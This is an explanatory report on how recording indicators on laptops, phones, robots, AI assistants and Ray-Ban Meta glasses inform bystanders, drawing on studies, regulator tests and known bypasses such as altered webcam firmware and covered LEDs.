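# How AI Agents Show What They See, Hear and Record

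## What an agent observes, and how people nearby could know

People now use robots, camera glasses and AI software around others who have not chosen to use them. A delivery robot steers using cameras that also capture passers-by. A meeting assistant, which is software that records, transcribes or summarises a conversation, picks up every voice on a call. A computer-use agent, which is an AI system that acts through a mouse, keyboard, browser or connected accounts, reads whatever is on the screen, including other people's messages. Makers often add an indicator, which is a light, sound, icon, movement or notice meant to show that a sensor or recording is active.

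In an invented example, Ines and Tom sit at one desk in an office, on a video call with a supplier. Ines has switched on a meeting assistant, which transcribes the call. She is also sharing her screen, which a computer-use agent reads to fill in a purchase form for her. A delivery robot passes behind them. During the call, a message from Leila, a colleague in another building, pops up on the shared screen. The robot has a blue lamp, the call window has a recording icon, and the browser has a coloured border while the agent is working. Tom can see all three indicators, although he switched on none of these systems, but Leila can't see any of them.

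### Six layers of observation

An agent's observation scope is everything it senses, infers, stores, sends on and reuses at a given moment. Splitting this scope into six layers is helpful because a system can be active in one layer and idle in another.

| Layer | What happens | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A sensor takes in light, sound or screen content for a moment | The robot's camera registers Tom's chair so that the robot can steer round it |
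| Inference | Software derives something further from the raw signal | Software matches Tom's face to a staff photo |
| Capture | The system stores images, sound or screen content | The agent saves a screenshot with Leila's message in it |
| Transmission | Data go to a company or a remote operator | The robot gets stuck at a door and sends live video to an operator |
| Retention | Stored data stay in place for days or years | The transcript outlasts the contract with the supplier |
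| Reuse | Someone puts the data to a new purpose | The assistant's vendor trains a speech model on the call |

The layers can occur in a different order, and one does not imply the next. CNIL's *Smart glasses* compendium (2026), in which the French data protection authority collected the positions of G7 privacy regulators, describes an advertising screen with a built-in camera. Software estimates a passer-by's age or gender from the face and picks an advertisement to match. Japan's regulator holds that the operator must make this purpose clear even if it deletes the image immediately. The screen senses and infers but stores almost nothing. When an operator watches a robot's live video without saving it, there is transmission without capture.

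The later layers can involve many people. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) gives the example of a video doorbell that films pedestrians. The footage goes to the vendor's cloud, the vendor shares flagged clips with a subcontractor, and the owner posts one clip to a community group. The paper also cites a real case from 2023, when the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, after finding that employees and contractors could watch customers' videos without consent. The people in those videos included neighbours and delivery workers who had never been Ring's customers.

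One light cannot show all this, partly because it has only two states, while six layers that can each be on or off give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Some of these never occur, since no company can retain what nobody stored, but the maker still has to decide which of the rest will turn the light on. If the light means "recording", it stays dark while the system senses and infers. A light that means "camera on" will be lit all day on a robot that navigates by camera, so people will learn almost nothing from it. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) reports a focus group with eight participants in which one design used a small light when the camera was merely on, and a larger blinking light with a repeating tone for active recording. This separates sensing from capture, but strangers have to know what the signals mean.

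The limits of place and time are harder to overcome. A circuit or program in the device controls the lamp, but much of the transmission, storage and analysis happens on a company's servers. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*. They design controls only for data collection, because transfer, storage and processing are typically back-end processes that people cannot reach. Recordings may also be reused long after the person has walked away. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, Soares (2026) reported in December that EU member states back changes to data protection law that could make it easier for companies to train AI models on recordings from smart glasses. A lamp on the glasses could not have shown, at the moment of filming, which recordings would later be used for training.

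The scope can also change while the hardware stays the same. The threats Liu and colleagues list include features added after installation, such as facial recognition or continuous recording in place of motion-triggered clips. The lamp may look the same after such a change.

### When a signal works

For a signal to be useful to Tom, it must be present, he must notice and understand it, it must be true, and he must be able to act on it. These five conditions adapt a computer security checklist from Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, which traces the steps at which a message such as a browser warning can succeed or fail in changing what a person does. In Cranor's terms, a recording lamp is a passive status indicator, available to anyone who looks but easy to ignore. Cranor did not mean the steps as a strict sequence, since people skip some and repeat others, and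 the same is true of the conditions here.

Smart glasses do not always signal to people nearby that they are observing. CNIL's *Smart glasses* notice (2026) describes the signals on glasses as limited in range and absent for certain uses, and some glasses keep their light off while an AI model answers a question about the scene.

Even when a device has an indicator light, people may miss it. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, points out in *Smart glasses* that lighting conditions and viewing angle can make the light hard to see. Bukhari and colleagues add that someone who is filling in a form at a bank, or facing the other way, can't be expected to spot a small LED. People also stop responding to indicators they see often, according to Cranor, who cites an eye-tracking study in which most people never looked for the lock icon that marks a secure web page. They have even less reason to look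 for a light on a stranger's glasses than for that icon, which was on their own screen and concerned their own data.

To understand an indicator, people need to know that it means something and which layers it covers. CNPD warns that people near a wearer may not know that smart glasses exist. Those people wouldn't recognize a white dot on the frame as a signal. Tom may know that the icon in the call window means "recording" but not whether the vendor keeps the audio.

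A recording light can be wrongly on when nothing is recording, or wrongly off when something is. Over time, false alarms give people reason to discount the light. A light that is off while the camera is running is worse than no light, because it gives people who know what the light means reason to think they aren't being recorded.

Tom could act on the signal by moving out of the frame, asking Ines to stop the transcript, or holding back what he was about to say. If he can do none of these, he understands the signal but can't act on it. Cranor cautions designers that people who get frequent, insistent warnings about hazards they cannot avoid learn to ignore warnings in general. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wants the warnings on smart glasses to be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". These criteria cover whether warnings are true and whether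 people notice them, but not what a person should do next.

A small calculation shows how the conditions add up. All the figures are invented. Take 100 encounters between a passer-by and a robot with a recording lamp. In 50 of them the passer-by registers whether the lamp is lit or dark (noticed, 0.5). In 80 the passer-by knows what lit and dark mean (understood, 0.8). In 95 the lamp matches what the camera is really doing (true, 0.95). Then

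0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.38

and in about 38 encounters out of 100 the signal succeeds. If only half of those 38 people could do anything about it, 19 would be left. The weakest condition matters most. A lamp that was never wrong would raise 0.38 only to 0.40, while a lamp that 80 people in 100 noticed would raise it to about 0.61.

The multiplication assumes that the three conditions are independent, so that people who notice the lamp are no more likely than others to know its meaning, and the lamp is no more likely to be wrong at one moment than at another. Without that assumption, the result could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5. It is 0.25 if the failures never coincide, because 50 + 20 + 5 = 75 of the 100 encounters then fail. It is 0.5 if every misunderstanding and every false lamp occurs when the passer-by has missed the lamp anyway. Real encounters probably break the assumption in both directions.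 People who know what the lamp means are more likely to look for it, which raises the result. But people cover a light to film unnoticed, so the five false lamps are not random and may well include the recordings that the person in the picture would mind most.

### Raised phones, red lights and closed shutters

A phone that someone holds up to film meets most of these conditions without an indicator. The person has to take it out, raise it, point it and usually watch the screen, and each of these movements is visible from across a room. They are also hard to leave out, because they are part of taking the picture. CNIL contrasts phones, which the holder must take out and aim, with glasses, which film whatever the wearer looks at. But a phone can also record sound from inside a pocket, and a person who appears to be filming may be reading a message.

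Smart glasses let people record without raising a phone, and that is much of their appeal. Bruna (2026), in *The connected gaze*, a sociological study for the EDPB, interviewed 22 people, seven of whom used smart glasses. Many respondents valued being able to record a landscape or a concert without having to stop, get out a phone and frame the shot. The sample was small, and Bruna recruited the users mainly through online groups devoted to the devices, so the study cannot show how common this preference is. It does show why designers face an awkward problem, since people nearby relied on those same actions to tell when someone was recording. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) describes data collection as near-invisible and notes that some glasses have microphones that can pick up background conversations the wearer is not part of.

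A built-in camera also doesn't show people whether it is recording. The office robot points its camera down the corridor to see where it is driving, and it looks the same whether it discards or stores each frame. Ines's computer-use agent has no body to watch. In both cases, people depend on an added signal to know what the agent is recording.

Added signals either rely on convention or are physically tied to the state they show. A red light means "recording" by convention. It doesn't control the camera, so a fault, a sticker or altered software can make what people see differ from what the camera is doing. A closed shutter shows that the camera is taking no pictures because it blocks light from the lens, and people understand this without instruction. Do and colleagues build on that intuition and note that many laptop owners distrust the webcam's indicator light and cover the camera with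 tape. Bukhari and colleagues report an earlier study by Koelle and others in which participants strongly preferred physical shutters to LEDs, for much the same reason.

Do and colleagues suggest linking a sensor's power supply to its indicator lamp, so that the sensor cannot run unless the lamp is lit. If the wiring is sound, the lamp is much more likely to show correctly whether the sensor is on. But passers-by have no more reason to believe it, because they cannot tell it from a lamp that software switches on and off.

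Shutters have limits. They block images but not sound, which passes through closed doors, as Do and colleagues point out. People cannot tell from an open shutter what happens to the images after the camera captures them. A robot that steers by its camera cannot close the shutter and keep moving. People's intuitions about physical barriers can also be wrong. The same paper cites a finding that metal sleeves sold to shield contactless cards may not fully block the signal. Do and colleagues study only devices that people own and operate themselves, so the gains in trust they report apply to owners. The preference in Koelle's study is better evidence of whether a shutter reassures people in front of the camera.

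### The bystander

Liu and colleagues define bystanders as people within a device's capture range who have no contract with its vendor. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, follows Yao and others in defining them as people who are subject to data collection but neither own the device nor have any meaningful say over it. The two definitions usually cover the same people, but Tom may be an exception. He may well have an account, and so a contract, with the company behind the meeting assistant, yet he has no control over Ines's recording. For agents of several kinds, a broader definition is more useful, in which a bystander is anyone whose data an agent takes in but who is not its user. This includes both Tom and Leila, even though Leila is nowhere near a sensor.

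People move in and out of this role. Tom may run his own assistant on the next call, and Bruna found that people are increasingly both observer and observed. While the role lasts, though, Tom has far less control over the recording than Ines. She accepted terms of service, and she can change the settings, delete the transcript or cancel her subscription. Tom has no account, settings or contract that covers the recording. He may not know what the system collects or who has access to it. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) describes this gap as common among people in homes with smart devices. Tom can ask Ines to stop because they are colleagues on equal terms. A cleaner in a house with cameras, or a job applicant on a call with a prospective employer, has more to lose by asking.

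Vendors tend to leave the matter to the user. Liu and colleagues read the privacy policies of 20 doorbell and camera brands and found that some acknowledged bystanders, but only in disclaimers that passed responsibility to the device's owner. But under European law, a company that decides why and how to process the data is a controller with its own duties, even where the household exemption frees a private user. Bystanders may have legal rights to see, correct or erase data, but they can do little with those rights if they do not know that the data exist, a problem the CNIL compendium raises about glasses in particular. Similarly, Leila has no reason to ask for the screenshot of her message to be deleted unless Ines or the agent's vendor tells her about it.

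## The camera light on laptops and the recording dot on phones

Webcams have had a small light beside the lens since they first appeared (Yirka, 2013, *Researchers describe how to cause older Apple computers to video record*). It mainly warns laptop users that someone elsewhere may be watching them. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes intruders who took control of laptops remotely, filmed people undressed and demanded money to keep the pictures private. It also mentions a Pennsylvania school district that paid a settlement in 2010 after reports that administrators had spied on students at home through school laptops. The people filmed in these cases were using the laptops themselves, so the light faced the person it was meant to warn.

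### Who notices the light

Portnoff and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether users notice the light when it comes on unexpectedly. They recruited 98 people aged 18 to 72 through a Craigslist advertisement in June 2014 and told them the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Everyone used the same model of Toshiba laptop, which has a blue light next to the webcam lens. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read a passage, write an essay, play the number game 2048 or watch a recorded talk for 10 to 15 minutes. Sometime after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and the light came on. Participants then took a short paper reasoning test on the desk in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds.

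Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, without mentioning the webcam. On the next page they listed possible events, such as a light turning on or the screen flickering, and asked which had occurred. A second experiment, with 81 new participants, compared the ordinary light with a redesigned indicator. The table gives the share of people who reported the indicator in each case.

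| Indicator | Computer task, unprompted | Computer task, from the list | Paper task, unprompted | Paper task, from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, first experiment (98 people) | 27.6% | 44.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Light, second experiment (37 people) | 16.2% | 40.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Light plus on-screen symbol (44 people) | 65.9% | 93.2% | 40.9% | 59.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 45% comes from the list. With 98 people, its margin of error is about ten percentage points. A list can prompt people to claim they saw something they didn't, so the researchers also checked the webcam recordings. In 46 of the 94 recordings they had permission to use, or 49%, the participant looked at the camera during the computer task. That is close to 45%, but the researchers had no recordings made with the light off for comparison, so some participants may have looked at it by chance. The unprompted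 figure may be lower partly because people who saw the light and thought it normal had nothing unexpected to report.

The type of computer task made no statistically significant difference to how many people noticed the light, but with only 20 to 28 people per task, the study could easily have missed one. Moving from the screen to paper made a very large difference. Almost nobody working on paper noticed the light, even though the laptop was still in front of them.

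Not everyone who noticed the light understood it. Of the 44 people who picked the light from the list, 20 did not also pick "the webcam began recording". The other 24, about a quarter of the original 98, picked both. The true figure may be higher, since some people may have missed the instruction that they could choose more than one answer.

The redesigned indicator was a translucent red picture of a camera that filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into the top right-hand corner and kept blinking, for ten seconds in all. The researchers used only the video task this time. Of the 44 people who got the new symbol, 41 noticed it, but it didn't improve understanding. Only 11 of them reported that the webcam had begun recording, compared with 14 of the 37 who got the light alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Several people remembered red arrows or shapes.

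We can't tell from the experiment which feature of the symbol worked, because it differed from the light in size, colour and movement. Blinking alone may not be enough. In a pilot, the team made the ordinary light blink once every two seconds and found no significant improvement, though the hardware could not make it blink any faster. Everyone also did the computer task before the paper task, so people who had seen the symbol once may have been more likely to see it again.

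Even people who notice a light may not treat it as a warning. Before their experiments, Portnoff and colleagues surveyed 492 webcam owners online, and 19 said that their light had once come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen attributed this to normal behaviour or human error. The other had ransomware, malicious software that demands payment, and covered the camera with black tape. Most of the 18 may well have been right, but a real intrusion would look to them like another harmless glitch.

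These results are about users, not bystanders, because cubicle walls stopped the participants from seeing one another's laptops. The paper task comes closest to a bystander's situation, because people were near the camera with their attention elsewhere, and about 5% of them noticed the light. Somebody sitting off to the side, as Tom does at Ines's desk, has a worse view of the light than they had and probably wouldn't do much better in the same ten seconds. But a video call can last an hour, which gives him many more chances to look up. He may also have reason to check for a light, whereas the participants didn't know the study involved cameras. The 5% is therefore a reason for pessimism about bystanders, but not an estimate of how many of them notice. The study also couldn't test whether a bystander who noticed the light would know who was recording or feel able to object.

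### A light that could stay dark

Portnoff and colleagues assumed that the light would come on whenever the camera did, although they knew of an exception. In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) had shown that some older MacBook laptops and iMac desktops could capture video with the light off.

Apple had designed those cameras with a hardware interlock, wiring meant to prevent a sensor from running while its indicator is off. AppleInsider's *Researchers find way to activate iSight cameras without alerting users* explains that the light and the sensor both followed the standby signal, an electrical signal that tells the sensor to sleep or wake, so they came on together. But the camera also had firmware, a small built-in program, and the researchers found that altered firmware could make the sensor ignore the standby signal. The sensor then ran while the signal was still set to "sleep",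 so the light stayed off.

The wiring worked as Apple had designed it, but it connected the light to an instruction sent to the sensor, so the light could match the instruction without matching what the camera was doing. This kind of interlock is reliable only if the sensor always follows the signal, and in these machines that depended on software that someone else could replace.

An ordinary program could make the change without administrator rights, and the intruder did not have to touch the computer. Cluley's *Webcam spying without turning on the LED?* lists the affected machines as the iMac G5 and early Intel-based Macs up to roughly 2008. Brocker and Checkoway also built an addition to the operating system that stops ordinary programs from altering the camera's firmware. They had told Apple about the problem, and AppleInsider quotes them as saying that Apple's employees followed up several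 times without mentioning any plan to fix it.

People may have used the weakness before the paper appeared. Yirka reports that, according to the two researchers, the FBI had known for several years how to record without turning on the light. Cluley recalls that a well-known victim of webcam spying said earlier in 2013 that the light never came on, and admits having doubted the claim. The Johns Hopkins result makes the victim's account more plausible but does not show how the intruder in that case worked.

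As with Apple's old cameras, the light on some other companies' laptops can be disabled. Cluley notes that researchers at Errata Security did this on a Dell laptop running Windows. *Lights Out* (2024), a conference talk, showed that malicious software could turn off the light on a few older ThinkPad laptops while the camera kept recording. These findings apply to particular models, and a laptop with a different camera may be more or less vulnerable.

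Portnoff and colleagues observe that many people wrongly think nobody can disable a laptop's camera light without tampering with the hardware. Others have stopped trusting the light at all, which Do and colleagues attribute partly to press reports of police and criminals disabling it. People who ignore the light lose useful information, since on most laptops it is probably accurate most of the time.

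### Dots on phone screens

Phones show a coloured dot at the top of the screen instead of a separate light. Apple introduced the dots with iOS 14, green for the camera and orange for the microphone. Android phones have had a green dot since Android 12, according to InternetUA's *Зелена точка на смартфоні світиться не просто так* (2026). Apple and Google added the dots after reports that some apps, even simple torch apps, were secretly collecting and selling data. A user who sees the dot for no obvious reason can swipe down from the top of the screen to find out which app is responsible. A laptop light doesn't identify the app, so it gives the user less to act on.

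Some people don't know what the recording dot means. InternetUA describes the green dot as a sign that the camera or microphone is in use, and in some cases location too. Engadget was still explaining it to Samsung owners in June 2026, in *What that tiny green dot on your Samsung phone is telling you* (Moon, 2026). *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, asked participants about an orange microphone dot. One thought it showed whether a colleague was available, like the status dots in Microsoft Teams. Another guessed Wi-Fi because the dot was near the Wi-Fi icon, and a third had no guess. The sample was very small, so these answers are weak evidence of how common the confusion is, but both wrong guesses were sensible because phones and office software use small coloured dots for many things.

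A more basic problem for bystanders is that the dot is on the owner's side of the phone. If someone points the rear camera at Tom, the green dot appears on the screen, which faces away from him. Apple and Google designed the dots to warn owners about their apps, and the position suits that purpose.

A sound would reach people on both sides of the phone, although they may not notice it. *Aware* (2016) describes an experiment in which malicious software took a hidden photo while participants, mostly students, browsed the web on a phone they were holding. The phone made its shutter sound, and 18% correctly noticed it. *Aware* proposes that the phone instead block any use of the camera or microphone that does not follow from something the user has just done. Owners would then not have to watch for a dot, but the system could not protect Tom from an owner who presses the button.

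The dots can also fail when someone has broken into the phone. Smalley reported in *Research* in early 2026 that Predator, a commercial spyware product linked to the surveillance of politicians and activists, can hide both the green and the orange dot on an iPhone while it records. According to AppleInsider, the spyware can do this only after it has taken deep control of the phone, and the research describes no new flaw in iOS. For most owners, whose worry is an app with too many permissions, the dot remains good evidence because legitimate apps cannot turn it off. But a missing dot is little evidence that a phone isn't recording for the people Predator's customers target, who have the most to fear from a hidden recording.

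### Indicators that software cannot easily switch off

The weakness in the old MacBooks is a reason to use the stricter interlock that Do and colleagues suggest, which ties the light to the sensor's power supply. The light would then come on even if altered firmware ignored instructions. The circuit must also keep the light on long enough for someone to see it, because a camera can take a still picture in a fraction of a second.

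Apple's *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* states that the camera "can’t activate without the camera indicator light also turning on", and recommends relying on the light instead of a camera cover. The page doesn't explain how the wiring ensures this. Apple had meant the earlier interlock to make it electrically impossible for the camera to run without the light, so a cautious owner might want to know what changed.

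A dot on a screen needs a different solution because it consists of ordinary pixels, which software with enough control over the device could draw over. Apple uses a part of the system that the main operating system does not control to draw the dot. In its platform security guide, Apple says that the MacBook Neo, a laptop with no separate camera light, is designed so that untrusted software cannot use the camera without also lighting the on-screen indicator. This is meant to hold even if the software has "root or kernel privileges", meaning it has taken over the main operating system.

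Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) gives more detail from the developer Guilherme Rambo. The code for the dot runs in an exclave, an isolated area with its own small operating system and very few channels to the main one, and draws the dot directly onto the screen hardware. Rambo considers the result "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light". The same protection applies to the microphone's dot, while the wired light on other MacBooks covers only the camera.

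Apple used the design before the Neo, first in the M4 iPad Pro, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone 16 has the same new privacy feature as the M4 iPad*. The site then found the same mechanism in the software for all iPhone 16 models. Apple's guide describes the protection only for the Neo's camera, so the evidence here for the other devices is 9to5Mac's report.

| Device | Camera indicator | Same protection for the microphone? | Basis |
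|---|---|---|---|
| Recent MacBook Air and MacBook Pro | Green light wired to the camera | No | Apple for the camera, Daring Fireball for the microphone |
| MacBook Neo | On-screen dot from the isolated area | Yes | Apple for the camera, Rambo for the microphone |
| iPad Pro with M4 | On-screen dot from the isolated area | Yes | Rambo |
| iPhone 16 models | On-screen dot from the isolated area | Yes | 9to5Mac, from the phone's software |
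| Earlier iPhones with iOS 14 or later | On-screen dot that ordinary system software triggers | No | 9to5Mac |

The isolated dot should be much harder for spyware like Predator to hide, because controlling the main operating system would no longer be enough. In March 2026, it was still unclear whether this held in practice. heise's *MacBook Neo* noted that Predator had hidden the dots on at least iOS 18, but that nobody had reported whether this also worked on the iPhone 16.

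The security researcher Stefan Esser has announced a Black Hat Asia talk about breaking into exclaves on Apple's newest devices, with an AI agent finding many of the bugs. According to the abstract, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights*, the indicator light "became the goal". The talk is meant to cover what it takes to tamper with the light, but the abstract does not state that anyone has kept it dark while the camera was running. If the talk does show that, it would no longer be reasonable to call the isolated dot almost as good as a wired light, at least until Apple fixed the bugs. The dot would still be harder to defeat than those on older iPhones, because an attacker must break into two systems instead of one.

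Kovacs (2026), in *Apple Reveals How Secure Exclaves Shield Camera and Microphone Data*, reports that Apple now also uses exclaves to isolate the data from "ambient sensing" on new iPhones and on HomeView, an Apple product for the home. Ambient sensing uses the camera and microphone to follow what is happening nearby and to recognize people who have enrolled their face and voice. Apple says in the announcement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* that ambient sensing must never record audio or video, and that neither apps nor Apple can access the data.

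According to the same announcement, the device will give a tamper-resistant signal whenever its sensors are "fully active". That wording seems to allow the camera and microphone to work at other times with the indicator off. HomeView can recognize up to six enrolled people, and it presumably has to examine a visitor's face to tell that the visitor isn't one of them. If ambient sensing does not count as fully active, the visitor gets no signal while this happens. Keeping the data in an exclave greatly limits what anyone could do with it, and many visitors might not object if they knew. But the indicator would then mean that something can capture or pass on the sensor data, and a visitor who sees no dot could easily conclude that the sensors are off.

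All these designs protect the indicator from software, but they don't stop an owner from covering it with tape. Some camera glasses therefore add tamper detection, in which the device checks that its light is uncovered.

### The microphone

A camera light often doesn't show whether the microphone is on. Consumer Reports' *Webcam Security* describes a test of seven external webcams. On six of them, the light went off when the tester turned off the camera in a video call, although the microphone was still on. Only the light on Microsoft's LifeCam Studio stayed on while either sensor was on. The manufacturers of the other six replied that the lights were working as intended. They were right in that the lights were only meant to show whether the camera was on, but a buyer who sees one light on a device with two sensors has no way to know that.

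The orange dot on phones and on the MacBook Neo fills this gap for the person looking at the screen. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes another protection, which needs no light: closing the lid cuts off the microphone on all Mac laptops with Apple's own processors, and on earlier ones with its T2 security chip. On most of these, a sensor in the lid triggers circuitry that no software can reprogram, which cuts off the microphone within about half a second. iPads from 2020 onwards also cut off the microphone when the owner closes a compatible case. Apple leaves the camera connected on the laptops because the closed lid blocks its view.

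A closed lid is easier for a bystander to check than a small light, since anyone in the room can see it. But few people are likely to know whether closing it turns off the microphone, and a laptop from another maker may leave the microphone on. Closing the lid also helps only when nobody needs the computer. On the call with the supplier, Ines might turn off her camera halfway through to save bandwidth. If she is using one of the six webcams, its light goes out. Tom could reasonably assume he is no longer part of the call and start talking about the supplier's prices while the meeting assistant is still transcribing.

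## The recording light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses and its rivals

The light on camera glasses has to warn other people that the owner is recording, whereas a laptop's camera light warns the owner about intruders. An owner who wants to hide the light on the glasses therefore has the device in hand and plenty of time. The people who need to see it are often walking past in daylight, and some have never heard of the product.

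Meta has sold camera glasses under the Ray-Ban brand since 2021. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that they have had a recording light from the start. On the original model, Ray-Ban Stories, the light was very small, and in September 2021 the Irish and Italian data protection authorities questioned whether it could alert people that someone was filming them. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses of 2023 have a larger, blinking light and a sensor that should block recording when something covers the light. Meta calls the 2023 model Gen 1 and its successor Gen 2, although Ray-Ban Stories came before both.

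### What the light does in each mode

The recording light behaves differently depending on whether the wearer takes a photo, records a video or asks Meta's AI assistant about the scene. The table combines Meta's description with tests by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who is responsible for Meta's services in Germany. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes those tests in detail.

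| What the wearer does | Light on Gen 1 | Light on Gen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo | Bright flash of about a second | Brief blink |
| Records a video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
| Asks the AI about the scene | Dim glow | Stays off |

From Gen 1 to Gen 2, the light improved for video but got worse for AI questions. Hamburg's investigators found the Gen 2 video pattern somewhat easier to see because the contrast is higher. When someone wearing Gen 2 glasses asks the AI to translate a menu or identify a building, however, the camera operates with the light off. Meta designed the glasses this way, and its own documents describe AI modes in which the camera works without the light, as Knake (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?*.

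Meta explains in *Privacy, built in every pair* that the light blinks when the glasses capture something "for your gallery", meaning the wearer's collection of photos and videos. Images for AI questions don't go into the gallery. The light therefore alerts people nearby to a holiday photo that never leaves the wearer's phone, but on Gen 2 it doesn't alert them to an image taken for Meta's AI.

Images captured without the recording light may well be seen by more people than those captured with it. Contractors sometimes review material that wearers share with Meta AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, although Meta filters it to remove identifying information. Meta also trains its models on European users' exchanges with the assistant unless they object. A lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that workers in Kenya who reviewed footage from the glasses for AI training saw people changing clothes and using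 the bathroom. The allegations concern what wearers' own glasses captured at home, but a visitor in the same bathroom would have had no more warning than the owner.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the light off when a device analyses an image on the spot and discards it. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, distinguishes a camera that processes an image to perform a function from one that stores a recording. If every brief use of a camera set off a light, people would see so many lights that they would stop paying attention. The argument is much weaker when the image goes to a company whose contractors may look at it.

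Asking the AI questions is a significant use of the glasses. In July 2026 Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland. Someone who can't see well may ask about their surroundings dozens of times a day and rarely take a photo to keep. People nearby could spend a whole day in front of a working camera without seeing the recording light come on.

In *Smart Classes im Krankenhaus*, which answers questions about smart glasses in hospitals, Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI) notes that the light shows only that the camera is in use. On Gen 2, the light doesn't show this reliably.

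The light also doesn't show what the microphones are doing. Gen 1 has five of them, and the assistant wakes when the wearer says "Hey Meta" or "OK Meta". Hamburg's investigators found that it responded almost only to the wearer's voice, which they attributed to the direction the microphones point. False alarms were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis", and the glasses usually detected the mistake and stopped recording. But the glasses have to process sound before a wake phrase comes in order to recognize it, so the microphones are sensing for much of the time that the glasses are on. Meta says the glasses aren't always listening and are active only on command, which is a fair description of when they record but not of when they sense sound.

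### What the Hamburg regulator tested

The Hamburg commissioner published a 53-page report on the glasses on 10 September 2026. The investigators took apart a Gen 1 Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, ran the companion app on a Google Pixel 7 phone, monitored the app's network traffic and asked Meta for the data it held. They also compared the recording light on both generations, according to Nicolaus (2026) in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*.

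The investigators found that people can regularly make out the recording light only if they are very close to the wearer and looking at the glasses almost head-on. In many settings it is hard to see, especially outdoors and in sunshine. In *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, Reuter (2026) quotes a passage in which the investigators write that people can perceive the light only to a limited extent, depending on distance, viewing angle and lighting. This wording is a safer guide to their findings than PPC Land's stronger description of the light as essentially invisible outdoors.

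Nicolaus points out that the report does not make clear from which distances and angles the investigators checked the light, so it is hard to tell how limited its visibility is. Without those figures, nobody can repeat the test or work out whether Tom would see the light from two metres away or only from one. Meta advertises "A light you can't miss" and describes significant testing to make it bright enough for daytime, but gives no results.

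Hamburg's finding is the more credible of the two. The commissioner has no commercial interest in the glasses, and Luxembourg's regulator had already warned that daylight and viewing angle can hide such lights. The investigators also knew what to look for and where, so an unprepared passer-by would probably miss the light more often. A photo is especially easy to miss because the flash lasts only about a second. In the Berkeley laptop experiment, almost nobody working on paper noticed a light that stayed on for ten times as long. People look at each other's faces when they talk, so a light on glasses is easier to notice in conversation than one on a laptop, but that doesn't help someone the wearer films from across a street.

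Another German authority, the Federal Network Agency, has reached a different conclusion about the light. The agency can ban devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secret recording, but it sees no grounds for banning the glasses because the light makes recording recognizable, as Nicolaus (2026) explains in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*. That reasoning applies at best to photos and videos. When Knake asked about AI modes that run with the light off, the agency replied that it could not currently share an assessment of them.

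Reporters at the German broadcaster SWR documented two cases in which people allegedly used smart glasses to film women secretly, one beside the Alster in Hamburg and the other at Oktoberfest in Munich. If the light is as hard to see as the Hamburg investigators found, the people filming would not have needed to tamper with it.

The investigators could observe the light more easily than the data, because they couldn't read the memory chip in the glasses and the app encrypted most of its traffic with Meta's servers. One channel they could read carried diagnostic information, including a persistent device identifier. They also found the app's timestamped log of whether the assistant was listening, processing, finished or inactive. The software therefore already tracks several states that a bystander might want to know about, but the light on the frame shows almost none of them.

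Wearers also had trouble deleting data. In autumn 2025, they could not delete all their chats with the assistant at once. Meta added that option in spring 2026, but the wearer's questions also stay in a separate voice log until the wearer clears it from another menu. Withdrawing permission to store voice recordings stops new ones from being saved but does not delete old ones. If Ines asked the glasses about something Tom had just said, she might delete the chat without realizing that a copy of her question remained in the log.

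### Covered and disabled lights

The glasses detect tampering with a light sensor next to the recording light. If the sensor is covered, the camera should refuse to work. This stops the simplest way of hiding the light, but the sensor only measures incoming light, not whether bystanders can see the recording light. Hamburg's investigators showed that some coverings hide the recording light completely without triggering the check. The old MacBooks had a similar weakness because their light responded to an instruction sent to the camera rather than to the camera itself.

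Meta could make the check stricter, but the glasses would then presumably block recording more often when nothing was wrong, for instance because of a stray hair or a hat brim. Customers would notice this immediately, whereas bystanders rarely find out about a recording that the check missed.

The glasses also checked for a covered light only when a video recording started, so a wearer could cover it afterwards and keep filming. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) compares this to an old games console that checked a disc only at startup.

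Other owners have had the light itself disabled. Sweezy (2026), in *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings*, reports that people were selling this as a service, and that some advertised on Facebook Marketplace, which belongs to Meta. With such a service, an owner needs no technical skill to film with the light off. The number of altered pairs is unknown, and bystanders can't tell an altered pair from an ordinary one that isn't recording.

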